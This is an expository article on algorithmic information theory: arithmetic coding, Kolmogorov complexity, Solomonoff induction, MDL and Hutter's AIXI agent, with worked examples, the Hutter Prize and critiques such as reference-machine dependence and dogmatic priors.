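# Solomonoff Induction, Kolmogorov Complexity and AIXI: The Theoretical Case That Compression Equals Intelligence

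## How are compression and prediction connected?

Lossless compression rewrites a file as a shorter file from which a program can rebuild the original exactly. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded algorithmic information theory in the 1960s, a branch of mathematics that connects compression to predicting what comes next. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended the theory to an ideal decision-maker named AIXI and, with Shane Legg, to a formal measure of intelligence. This work is the main theoretical support for the idea that compression equals intelligence.

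Hutter also funds a contest based on this idea. The Hutter Prize offers a nominal €500,000 to people who improve on the best compression of enwik9, a fixed one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia. As of June 2026, the contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024.

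In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter justifies the prize by arguing that whoever compresses better can predict better, and that predicting the environment well is key to acting well in it. Sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions over time, shows how to turn predictions into the best actions. Hutter illustrates the link between compression and prediction with a list of 1,000 digits that starts with 14159 and ends with 01989. Someone who recognises the decimals of π can replace the list with a short program that will also print the 1,001st digit, while someone who sees only noise can neither shorten the list nor guess what comes next.

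A predictor is easy to turn into a compressor, and engineers do so routinely. Turning a compressor into a predictor requires an extra condition.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a model reads a text one symbol at a time and, before each symbol, gives every candidate a probability. Arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into a compressed file. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each possible first symbol in alphabetical order, each as wide as its symbol's probability. It keeps the piece for the symbol that actually occurs, divides that piece in proportion to the model's next set of probabilities, and repeats this until the text ends. The final interval belongs to this text alone. Its width is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the symbols that occurred, which is the probability p it gave to the whole text. The compressed file is a binary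 fraction that identifies this interval.

For example, suppose a model of a two-letter alphabet always gives "a" a probability of 3/4 and "b" 1/4. To encode "ab", the coder first keeps the interval from 0 to 0.75, then the top quarter of that interval, from 0.5625 to 0.75. Every binary fraction that begins 0.101 lies inside this final interval, so the three bits 101 are enough. The ideal length, −log₂(3/16), is about 2.4 bits.

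The actual code length exceeds the ideal, −log₂ p, by at most 2 bits, however long the file is. Each additional bit halves the stretch of the line that a binary fraction covers, and once that stretch is at most half as wide as the interval, one such stretch must fit inside it. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses the same bound. For comparison, the record compressed size of enwik9 is about 886 million bits.

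To decompress, a second copy of the model makes the same predictions, checks which piece the fraction falls in, outputs that symbol, and repeats the process for the next one. This works only if both copies compute exactly the same probabilities. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) argues that people are good at telling likely sentences from unlikely ones but cannot compress text, because no two people agree exactly on the probabilities and one person's estimates shift over time.

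People who train predictors usually score them by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the base-2 log losses for the separate symbols add up to −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the whole text. Total log loss is therefore within about 2 bits of the compressed size, and improving one improves the other. Doubling the probability of the symbol that occurs saves one bit (He, 2026, *tufazip*).

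The same identity gives an average cost when the texts come from a random source. Write D for the source's true probabilities and Q for the model's. Then

expected code length ≤ H(D) + KL(D‖Q) + 2.

H(D) is the entropy of the source, the smallest average number of bits any code can achieve, even one designed with perfect knowledge of D. KL(D‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed because of the model's errors. It is zero only when Q equals D, so a model can approach the minimum only by getting the probabilities right.

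### From a compressor back to a predictor

A compressor can also make predictions, even if it doesn't use probabilities internally. A simple method is to compress the text so far, compress it again with each candidate for the next symbol attached, and give a candidate that adds k bits a weight of 2 to the power of −k. But files contain whole numbers of bits, so every weight is rounded to a power of two. Mazor and colleagues point out that for a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, such weights are wrong by a constant amount at every symbol, and the total loss grows with the length of the text.

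A compressor for whole texts can be turned into a predictor by feeding random bits to its decompressor and using the probability of each output as the predicted probability of that text. If the compressor gives a text x a codeword of L bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, then the random bits start with that codeword with probability 2^−L, so the decompressor outputs x with at least that probability. The predictor's total log loss on x is therefore at most L bits, the length of the compressed text.

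The remaining problem is computing a single prediction in reasonable time. The probability of the next symbol is the number of random strings that decode to the text so far followed by that symbol, divided by the number that decode to the text so far followed by anything. There are far too many strings to check one by one. But if the compressor preserves order, so that texts earlier in the alphabet get earlier codewords, then the strings that decode to texts with a given beginning form one unbroken run. A computer can find both ends of that run by repeatedly halving the search range.

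Mazor, Morgan and Pass model language models as efficient next-symbol predictors and prove that such predictors are equivalent to efficient order-preserving compressors. A compressor that averages within δ bits of the minimum gives a predictor that is also within δ bits of the minimum. Arithmetic coding, which preserves order by design, turns a predictor within δ bits of the minimum into a compressor within δ + 2 bits.

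The equivalence probably fails without the condition on order. A one-way function is one that a computer can evaluate quickly but that no efficient algorithm can invert with more than a negligible chance of success. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of modern cryptography relies on them. If they do exist, so do pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a random seed of n bits into, for example, 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Mazor and colleagues consider files that consist of such a 2n-bit string followed by its seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, since the decompressor can run the generator again, and this takes n bits, exactly the entropy of the source. A predictor reads from left to right, so it must predict the random-looking string before it reaches the seed. Any efficient predictor's average loss therefore exceeds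 the minimum by close to n bits or more, so these files have a fast, optimal compressor but no good fast predictor. If one-way functions do not exist (not even ones that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths), the condition on order is unnecessary, and any efficient compressor yields a predictor that is nearly as good.

This only slightly weakens the prize's argument. These files are artificial, and if the seed came first, a predictor could use n bits to encode it and then compute the rest. Hutter also notes in the Hutter Prize FAQ that most modern compressors consist of a predictor and an arithmetic coder, so they don't need to be converted into predictors. Still, the FAQ's claim that better compression provably means better prediction is too broad, because it is false for fast compressors in general if one-way functions exist.

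### The shortest program

Entropy is a property of a source, meaning a probability distribution over possible texts. But enwik9 is a single file that wasn't drawn from any known distribution. Kolmogorov complexity measures how far a single file can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen reference machine, which is a universal computer or, in effect, a programming language. The first million decimals of π look random, but they have a small K because a short program can print them.

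Text can be compressed only because it has regularities, and most strings cannot be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only about 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ files that are at least c bits shorter, and two different files cannot share one compressed version. So at most about one file in 2ᶜ can be shortened by c bits, and fewer than 0.4% of all files can be shortened by even one byte.

K depends on the choice of reference machine, but only up to a point. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

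|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is short. An interpreter for the second language, written in the first, followed by the shortest program for x in the second language, is itself a program for x in the first. The constant covers the length of the interpreters and does not depend on x. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found this invariance theorem, and Hutter (2007) writes in *Algorithmic information theory* that people often regard it as the birth of the field. The theorem means that K depends little on the choice of language for a file as long as enwik9, but it guarantees very little for a 50-bit string, because an interpreter is much longer than that.

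No program can compute K for every string. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many shorter programs. But the search program would be shorter than 10,000 bits (a wordier language might require a larger number), and it would print a string that no program that short can print. This contradiction, which Mahoney presents in four lines of code, rules out a program for K. Running every short program to see what it prints does not work either, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which.

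Anyone can set an upper limit on K by compressing a file, because the compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original. Each new record in the prize therefore lowers the upper limit on K(enwik9), but if a contestant ever reached K(enwik9) itself, nobody would know. The true value could be tiny. Hutter suggests, as a thought experiment, that if the universe follows simple computable laws, a program that simulates it and then locates the file might take up only a few kilobytes. A small K doesn't help a predictor that cannot find the program, though. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar", which have a very short description but look random to anyone without the key.

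### Counting the bits of the model

What links K to ordinary statistics is an inequality in Hutter's article. For any computable probability distribution P,

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + a constant.

One way to describe x is to describe a model and then encode x with the code that the model implies. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data given the model.

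Suppose a coin comes up heads 800 times in 1,000 flips, in no particular order. A fair-coin model needs almost no description, but it uses one bit for every flip, or 1,000 bits in all. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 uses 0.32 bits for each head and 2.32 bits for each tail, or about 722 bits in total. Its description must also include the 0.8. A thousand flips determine the coin's bias only to within about a percentage point, which leaves around 32 distinguishable values, and specifying one of them takes 5 bits. This is the usual ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter, where n is the number of flips. The fitted model therefore needs about 727 bits, compared with about 1,000 for the fair-coin model.

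A third model stores the sequence itself. It gives the observed flips a probability of 1, so encoding them takes no further bits, but the model takes 1,000 bits, so nothing is saved. It also makes no prediction for flip 1,001, whereas the fitted model gives heads a probability of 80%. The prize likewise counts the size of the decompressor, because otherwise a contestant could submit a one-gigabyte decompressor that prints enwik9 from an empty archive.

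The model's bits have to count in full. If they counted for half, the model that stores the sequence would total 500 bits, fewer than the fitted one. Counting a parameter as ½ log₂ n bits works only for simple families of models such as coin flips. Hutter points out in the Hutter Prize FAQ that one could write all of enwik9 into the digits of a single real number, which the formula would count as about 15 bits.

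Hutter states there that the model with the smallest total leads to the best predictions of future data, and refers readers to textbooks for proofs. The coin shows what such a claim has to assume. If someone swaps the coin after flip 1,000, the fitted model predicts badly, and nothing in the first 1,000 flips could have given a warning. (Solomonoff's universal prior, the predictive counterpart of K, weighs up every program that fits the data instead of settling on one model.)

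MDL also has a sequential, or prequential, form, which does not transmit the model's parameters. An initially untrained model predicts the first symbol, the coder encodes that symbol using the prediction, and the model learns from it before predicting the next. The decompressor recovers the symbols in the same order, so it can repeat each learning step and always has the same model. In the coin example, the model starts as if it had already seen one head and one tail, and always predicts using the proportions so far. The first flip takes exactly one bit to encode. If it lands heads, the model gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. Over the 1,000 flips, the total again comes to about 727 bits. Learning the bias still takes extra bits, but they come from poor early predictions instead of an explicit statement of the parameter. Memorising the data brings no benefit, because the model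 has to predict each symbol before it sees it.

Neural networks gain most from the sequential form, because their learned weights can take up more space than the text. In *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, Downing (2026) uses this form to compress enwik9 for the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a related contest that allows far more hardware than the Hutter Prize. The network has 163 million weights, which at two bytes each would fill about 326 MB, three times the size of the finished archive. Downing sends only a 4.33 MB pre-trained starting point, and the decompressor relearns the rest as it goes. This method saves space but is slow, taking about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors to compress or decompress the file.

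## Can one method learn to predict every computable pattern?

At the 1956 Dartmouth conference, John McCarthy suggested that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues does not have that form. McCarthy then asked whether one could reasonably predict the next symbols by finding a machine that prints the sequence so far and letting it continue. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), the discussion got stuck there. One difficulty is that many machines print the same beginning and then continue differently. Solomonoff's solution, outlined in a 1960 report and developed in two 1964 papers, was to combine the predictions of all such machines, giving more weight to those with shorter programs.

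### The universal prior

Suppose someone feeds a universal computer with coin flips, as if the flips were a program. Any particular 20-bit program turns up with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, and any particular 30-bit program is 1,024 times rarer. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

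A program ends, for this purpose, at the last bit the computer has read when it finishes printing x, so adding idle bits to a program doesn't count it twice. Solomonoff induction predicts by conditional probability. After the past x, the probability that the next symbol is a is

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

Suppose the data so far are ten repetitions of 01, and that only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01 ten times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. The real sum covers infinitely many programs, including some that store the data verbatim and then continue arbitrarily. But those programs must get longer as the data grow, while the repeating program stays at 20 bits.

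The 1964 papers left some mathematical problems. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if each has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the weights for each length add up to 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff worked around this by reducing the weights of longer strings further. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, removed the problem around 1970 by using monotone machines, which read their program once from left to right and write their output the same way, without erasing. On such a machine, the coin-flip experiment gives every x a definite probability.

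### A mixture of hypotheses

M is also a weighted average of other predictors. A universal machine can begin by reading a description of some other machine and then imitate that machine on the remaining coin flips. Sorting the programs by the machine they describe turns the sum into

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i, fed fair coin flips, prints an output that begins with x. The weight wᵢ is 2^−ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the length of machine i's description in bits. Each ν is a hypothesis about where the data come from. For example, an arithmetic decoder can turn fair flips into flips that land heads 80% of the time, so a coin with that bias is one of the hypotheses. The shortest description of a hypothesis ν takes K(ν) bits, so its weight is about 2^−K(ν).

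The list contains every semi-computable hypothesis. A hypothesis ν is semi-computable if some program can produce rising estimates that approach ν(x), the probability ν gives to the string x, even though there may be no way to tell how close they are. M itself is semi-computable, because a program can run all other programs in parallel and add 2^−length to its estimate whenever one of them prints x. The probabilities that a semi-computable hypothesis gives to the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Solomonoff disliked this and rescaled M to remove it, and Gács and Vitányi recall a long technical argument with Levin over the point.

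Including only computable probability distributions would be more natural. However, no program can list exactly those, because no general method can tell which programs always finish. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Levin's wider class as an attempt to get around this. A program can list all the machines if it may include those that get stuck, and the mixture of the whole class is itself a member.

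### The guarantee

The main result takes two lines. No term of the mixture is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term, and taking logarithms gives a statement about log loss:

M(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w(ν)).

The left side of the second line is M's total log loss on x, and −log₂ ν(x) is ν's total log loss. M's regret against ν is therefore at most log₂(1/w(ν)), or about K(ν) bits. This bound holds for every sequence, regardless of how it was generated. If ν has a 100-bit description, M's total log loss exceeds ν's by at most 100 bits, even over a billion symbols. The record Hutter Prize entry is a program that prints enwik9, so M's log loss on that file is at most the size of the entry plus the length of an interpreter for the contest's computer.

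The proof works for any mixture, including ones an engineer could run. An equally weighted mixture of 1,000 ordinary predictors has a regret of at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, against the best of them.

If a 100-bit program prints the sequence exactly, that program has no log loss, so M's total log loss is at most 100 bits. M loses at least one bit whenever it gives the right symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

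Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources in 1978. Let μ be a computable probability distribution that generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step, take the difference between M's probability that the next symbol is 1 and the true probability under μ, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

½ · K(μ) · ln 2,

leaving out a constant that depends on the reference machine. To prove it, one averages the regret bound over the sequences that μ generates. The average regret is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each symbol, and each divergence, in natural-logarithm units, is at least twice the squared difference.

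For a source with K(μ) = 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 34.7. A prediction that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to this total, so the expected number of such predictions is below 140. The expected number that are off by 0.1 or more is below 3,500. Poland and Hutter (2005) point out in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that the errors need not shrink steadily, so the theorem limits the number of bad predictions but gives no time by which M will have learned the pattern.

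Gács and Vitányi give the example of a binary sequence with the digits of π in the even positions and random digits in the odd positions. The probability that M assigns to the correct next digit approaches 1 for the digits of π and one half for the random digits. M thus learns which part of the sequence is predictable without being given the information that there are two parts.

The convergence theorem assumes that the source is computable. Poland and Hutter call this a very weak condition, and note that thinkers since Laplace have argued that nature is computable. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. The regret bound holds without this assumption. If nature is not computable, M may predict badly, but no computable predictor will beat it by more than a constant number of bits.

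### One program or all of them

Solomonoff induction keeps every hypothesis, whereas MDL picks one. The two nearly agree on how far a string compresses. Gács and Vitányi quote an inequality showing that −log₂ M(x) is never more than the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, and if that program is 1,000 bits long, the gap is at most about 20 bits. But a prediction depends on the difference between the compressed length of x and that of x with the next symbol attached. That difference is often less than one bit, so an error of a few bits can ruin the prediction.

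Poland and Hutter proved that both methods converge to the true probabilities if the true source is on the list of hypotheses, but with very different error bounds. If the source has weight w, the mixture's total expected squared error, summed over all possible symbols, is at most ln(1/w). For a single best hypothesis, the bound is a small multiple of 1/w. For a 100-bit source (w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰), the bound is about 69 for the mixture and more than 10³⁰ for the single hypothesis.

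One of their examples shows that the single-hypothesis predictor can do much worse than the mixture, so its larger bound isn't just a weakness of the proof. Suppose there are a million hypotheses with equal weights. Under the true one, the sequence consists of 1s forever. Under each of the others, the 1s give way to 0s at a different one of the first 999,999 positions. The single-hypothesis predictor compares the best hypothesis on which the next symbol is 1 with the best on which it is 0. At each of these positions, one surviving hypothesis switches to 0, and it has the same weight as the rest, so the predictor gives 0 and 1 equal chances every time. The mixture gives 0 a smaller chance because it counts all the surviving hypotheses, and nearly all of them predict another 1. Over the whole run, the single-hypothesis predictor's probabilities for 0 add up to about 500,000, and the mixture's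 add up to about 13.

Poland and Hutter also describe a milder case, with coin-flip sources, where the single hypothesis has a similarly large total error, but the error is spread so thinly over time that it would hardly matter in practice. They mention conditions under which the single hypothesis learns quickly, but leave open how far this extends to the universal list. This matters in practice because, as they observe, training one neural network with a penalty for complexity and then predicting with it is roughly the single-hypothesis method. Hutter's statement in the Hutter Prize FAQ that the model with the smallest total predicts best therefore needs a qualification, since the strong guarantee applies to the mixture rather than to a single model.

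### No computable predictor can do this

M is incomputable, and no computable substitute can match it. Hilary Putnam published the reason in 1963, in a critique of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose courses Solomonoff had attended in Chicago. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it fails to predict. At each step, we run the predictor on the sequence so far and make the next symbol 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise.

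The predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and output a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. For a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal chances, Putnam's recipe yields 00000…, one of the simplest patterns.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asks whether a simple, computable predictor could at least learn all fairly simple sequences. Putnam's construction limits how far this is possible. For any computable predictor, it produces a sequence that the predictor fails to learn, and the program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor's own. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

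Defenders of Solomonoff induction accept all this. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes M's incomputability as "not a bane but a requirement", since only an incomputable predictor can have bounded errors on every computable source. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability can be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" (quoted by Sterkenburg). On this view, M is an ideal that practical methods approximate by limiting the length and running time of the programs they consider. Gács and Vitányi recount that Solomonoff also tried to apply the theory by starting a company in the 1990s to predict stock prices, but eventually gave it up because "convergence was not fast enough".

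Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal is achievable even in this sense. Estimates of M(x) only rise as the computation continues, but a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, so its estimates can rise or fall. Anyone who needs a prediction must stop the computation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

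### Which reference machine?

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so predictions do too. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a sequence that starts with ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. But someone could design a language in which "ten 0s, then 1s" is a basic command and "0s forever" takes several lines. With that language as the reference machine, M can assign a higher probability to 1 than to 0 for the next symbol.

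This is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and otherwise blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the next one will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. "Green" seems simpler only in a language that doesn't have "grue" as a basic word.

The usual reply relies on the invariance theorem. If an interpreter from one machine to another takes 1,000 bits, switching machines raises M's total log loss by at most 1,000 bits on any sequence. Hutter tells students in his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that the choice "does not matter much". Given enough data, the predictions of any two versions of M also converge, except on a set of sequences to which M gives probability zero.

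For ten emeralds, though, 1,000 bits is more than enough to reverse the prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, answer that the machine matters only for short sequences, and that a forecaster can make a short sequence long by putting existing knowledge in front of the data. This helps if the machine is fixed before anyone sees the data, but not if it is designed afterward, because the designer can make the interpreter as long as they like. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. The theory therefore needs a reason to prefer ordinary machines to contrived ones, and the convergence results don't provide one because they hold for both.

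Neth argues that the replies about convergence and about approximation undermine each other. Different versions of M converge because each gives positive probability to every computable sequence, so none rules out anything that another allows. By Putnam's argument, any computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence positive probability. Neth then applies Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's theorem that when one predictor rules out something another allows, the second must give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement, however much evidence they share. So a defender who replaces M, which nobody can run, with a computable approximation loses the guarantee of convergence.

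One could try to avoid this by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth objects that this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. A defender might also say that M represents their real beliefs and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them, but Neth doubts that a physical person or machine can hold an incomputable set of beliefs.

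Neth's dilemma is about what can be guaranteed, and Neth doesn't claim that reasonable approximations disagree in practice. If two approximations are both mixtures that include the true source, the convergence result applies to each, so they come to agree. They can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them omits the true source. That is still a limitation, because nobody can check in advance whether a mixture includes the true source.

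### Does the preference for short programs do the work?

Sterkenburg disputes the common claim that Solomonoff induction mathematically justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The guarantee comes from including every hypothesis, since the proof of the regret bound needs only that each one has some positive weight. The proof would work equally well if a long program had a large weight and a short one had a tiny weight. Sterkenburg also points to a theorem that the same family of universal priors arises from mixtures with any computable positive weights, and even from feeding the machine certain kinds of biased bits, where a shorter program isn't always more probable.

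Occam's razor has some mathematical justification. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many hypotheses in an infinite list can have a weight above any given level, and most complex hypotheses must have very small weights. The weights also determine how many errors the predictor may make before it learns, which matters when data is limited. But the mathematics doesn't determine which hypotheses should have the large weights. That depends on the reference machine, and every predictor favours whatever is short in some code.

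Sterkenburg also concludes that the advice to approximate M, the "gold standard", rules out no computable prediction method and gives no reason to prefer one to another over the next thousand symbols. For any such method, good or bad, one can construct a universal machine that, within a given limit on program length and running time, imitates only that method. The method is then an approximation of M for that machine. Sterkenburg suggests that designers instead work out what assumptions their method makes and what kinds of data those assumptions suit.

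## Does better prediction make an agent more intelligent?

Solomonoff's theory covers predictors whose predictions don't affect what they observe, as when an astronomer forecasts an eclipse. In a 2000 report and a 2005 book, Hutter extended the theory to agents, whose actions affect what they observe next, as a chess player's moves change the rest of the game. This extension supports the last step in the Hutter Prize's argument, from predicting well to acting well.

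### From a predictor to an agent

In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of m cycles. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

If an agent knows its environment's probabilities, sequential decision theory gives a formula for its best action. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, explains that Hutter took this formula and did what Solomonoff had done for prediction, replacing the unknown true probabilities with a universal prior. The result is AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in cycle k on one line:

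aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The parentheses after each "max" or Σ show what it ranges over.

The formula is easiest to read starting from the right. The last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when the reference machine runs it with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input. Each program is a possible environment, weighted by its length ℓ(q). The sum excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. It plays the same role as M in Solomonoff induction, determining how much weight the agent gives each possible future.

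The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Multiplying each future's total reward by that future's weight and adding the results gives the expected total reward, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the choice.

The remaining symbols describe planning. For the last cycle, AIXI averages over everything the environment might return after each action, and picks the action with the best average. It then does the same for the cycle before, assuming it will choose the best action in the last one, and works back to the present. Maximums and sums alternate because the agent will see each result before it chooses again. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it plans for the opponent's best reply instead of averaging over all replies. With only two actions and two possible responses per cycle, 20 cycles have about a trillion possible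 futures.

### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, and the factor 2^−K(μ) gives simpler environments more weight. By this measure, IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic learner, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

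AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises its expected reward under a weighted mixture of environments. This expected reward is the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards in each environment, which is Υ. AIXI therefore has the highest possible Υ by definition, but only if AIXI and Υ use the same reference machine, the same environments and the same way of valuing future rewards.

Suppose there are only two possible environments and the agent makes a single choice. The first environment has a 10-bit program and gives a reward of 0.3 for action A and 0 for B. The second has a 12-bit program and gives 0 for A and 0.9 for B. The first gets four times the weight of the second, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to add up to 1. Action A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and B has 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AIXI chooses A. On another reference machine, both programs might take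 10 bits. The weights would then be equal, and AIXI would choose B, with an expected reward of 0.45 compared with 0.15 for A.

Υ contains no term for how well an agent compresses its observations, and it doesn't even require the agent to make predictions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an agent could store AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table, do anything afterwards, and score almost as high as AIXI if k is large enough. But filling in the table would require first working out what AIXI would do.

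### Bad reference machines

Switching reference machines increases a predictor's total log loss by at most the length of an interpreter. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. For any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They call the resulting prior a dogmatic prior.

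In one version, the punishing environment has about 99% of the weight, so AIXI expects a reward of at most about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it deviates from the policy. It follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. It never finds evidence against the threat, because the punishing environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture until the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter estimate that this machine needs an interpreter of only about 7 bits to imitate an ordinary one. A difference that would add about 7 bits to a predictor's lifetime loss can make an agent act badly indefinitely.

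This can happen even when the agent's task is prediction. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, which is enough for a dogmatic prior to keep AIXI following it, even though random guessing would do better. AIXI's internal predictions can still be excellent, because Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions. It correctly expects a wrong answer to earn nothing, but gives that answer because it expects something worse if it deviates from the policy. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choice, and it does succeed at sequence prediction.

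For an agent with a fixed lifetime, another machine makes all actions equally attractive. Each program for this machine begins with one bit per cycle, which determines whether the environment receives the agent's action or the opposite one in that cycle. Averaged over all programs, the agent's choices make no difference.

These results also show that Υ depends on the choice of universal machine. An AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Υ defined with another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine for which the policy's Υ score is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

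Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. If another agent acts differently from the policy at some point, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after the other agent's, so the other agent does worse in that environment. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence".

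Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural and discuss ways to exclude them. One way is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine each have a short interpreter for the other, but this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. It also wouldn't exclude every dogmatic prior. The interpreter for a dogmatic machine has to contain the policy that the machine enforces, but a policy like "do nothing" takes very few bits, so the interpreter can still be short.

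### Too little exploration

AIXI can fail to learn even without a contrived machine. If A instead pays 0.3 in both of the environments above, while B still pays nothing in the first and 0.9 in the second, choosing A reveals nothing about which environment the agent is in. With only one choice left, A is better, with an expected reward of 0.3 against 0.18 for B. With more than two choices left, trying B once is worthwhile, because a success would improve all later rewards. AIXI's planning takes this into account. But if the second environment has a weight of one in a million, trying B is worthwhile only if the agent has at least about 500,000 choices left.

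An agent with an unlimited lifetime usually discounts later rewards so the total stays finite. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the agent effectively plans about 20 cycles ahead. It will never try B, so it will never get the evidence that could change its beliefs.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average performance would approach the best possible in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau's result applies to every agent that, like AIXI, maximises expected reward under a fixed prior.

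AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, although people sometimes say it does. Legg gives a simple example of why no agent can always match one that knows the environment in advance. An agent must open one of two unmarked doors. One leads to endless reward and the other to none, and the agent cannot go back. If either door could be the rewarding one, any agent's choice is wrong in one of the two cases.

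Hutter proved only that if some agent can learn to act optimally in every environment of a given class, then an AIXI-like agent whose prior is restricted to that class can too. Legg and Hutter overstated this result in 2007 when they wrote that AIXI itself converges "in any environment where this is at all possible for a general agent". For example, several simple algorithms learn which of a row of slot machines pays best, but Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a worse machine, as long as that machine pays something.

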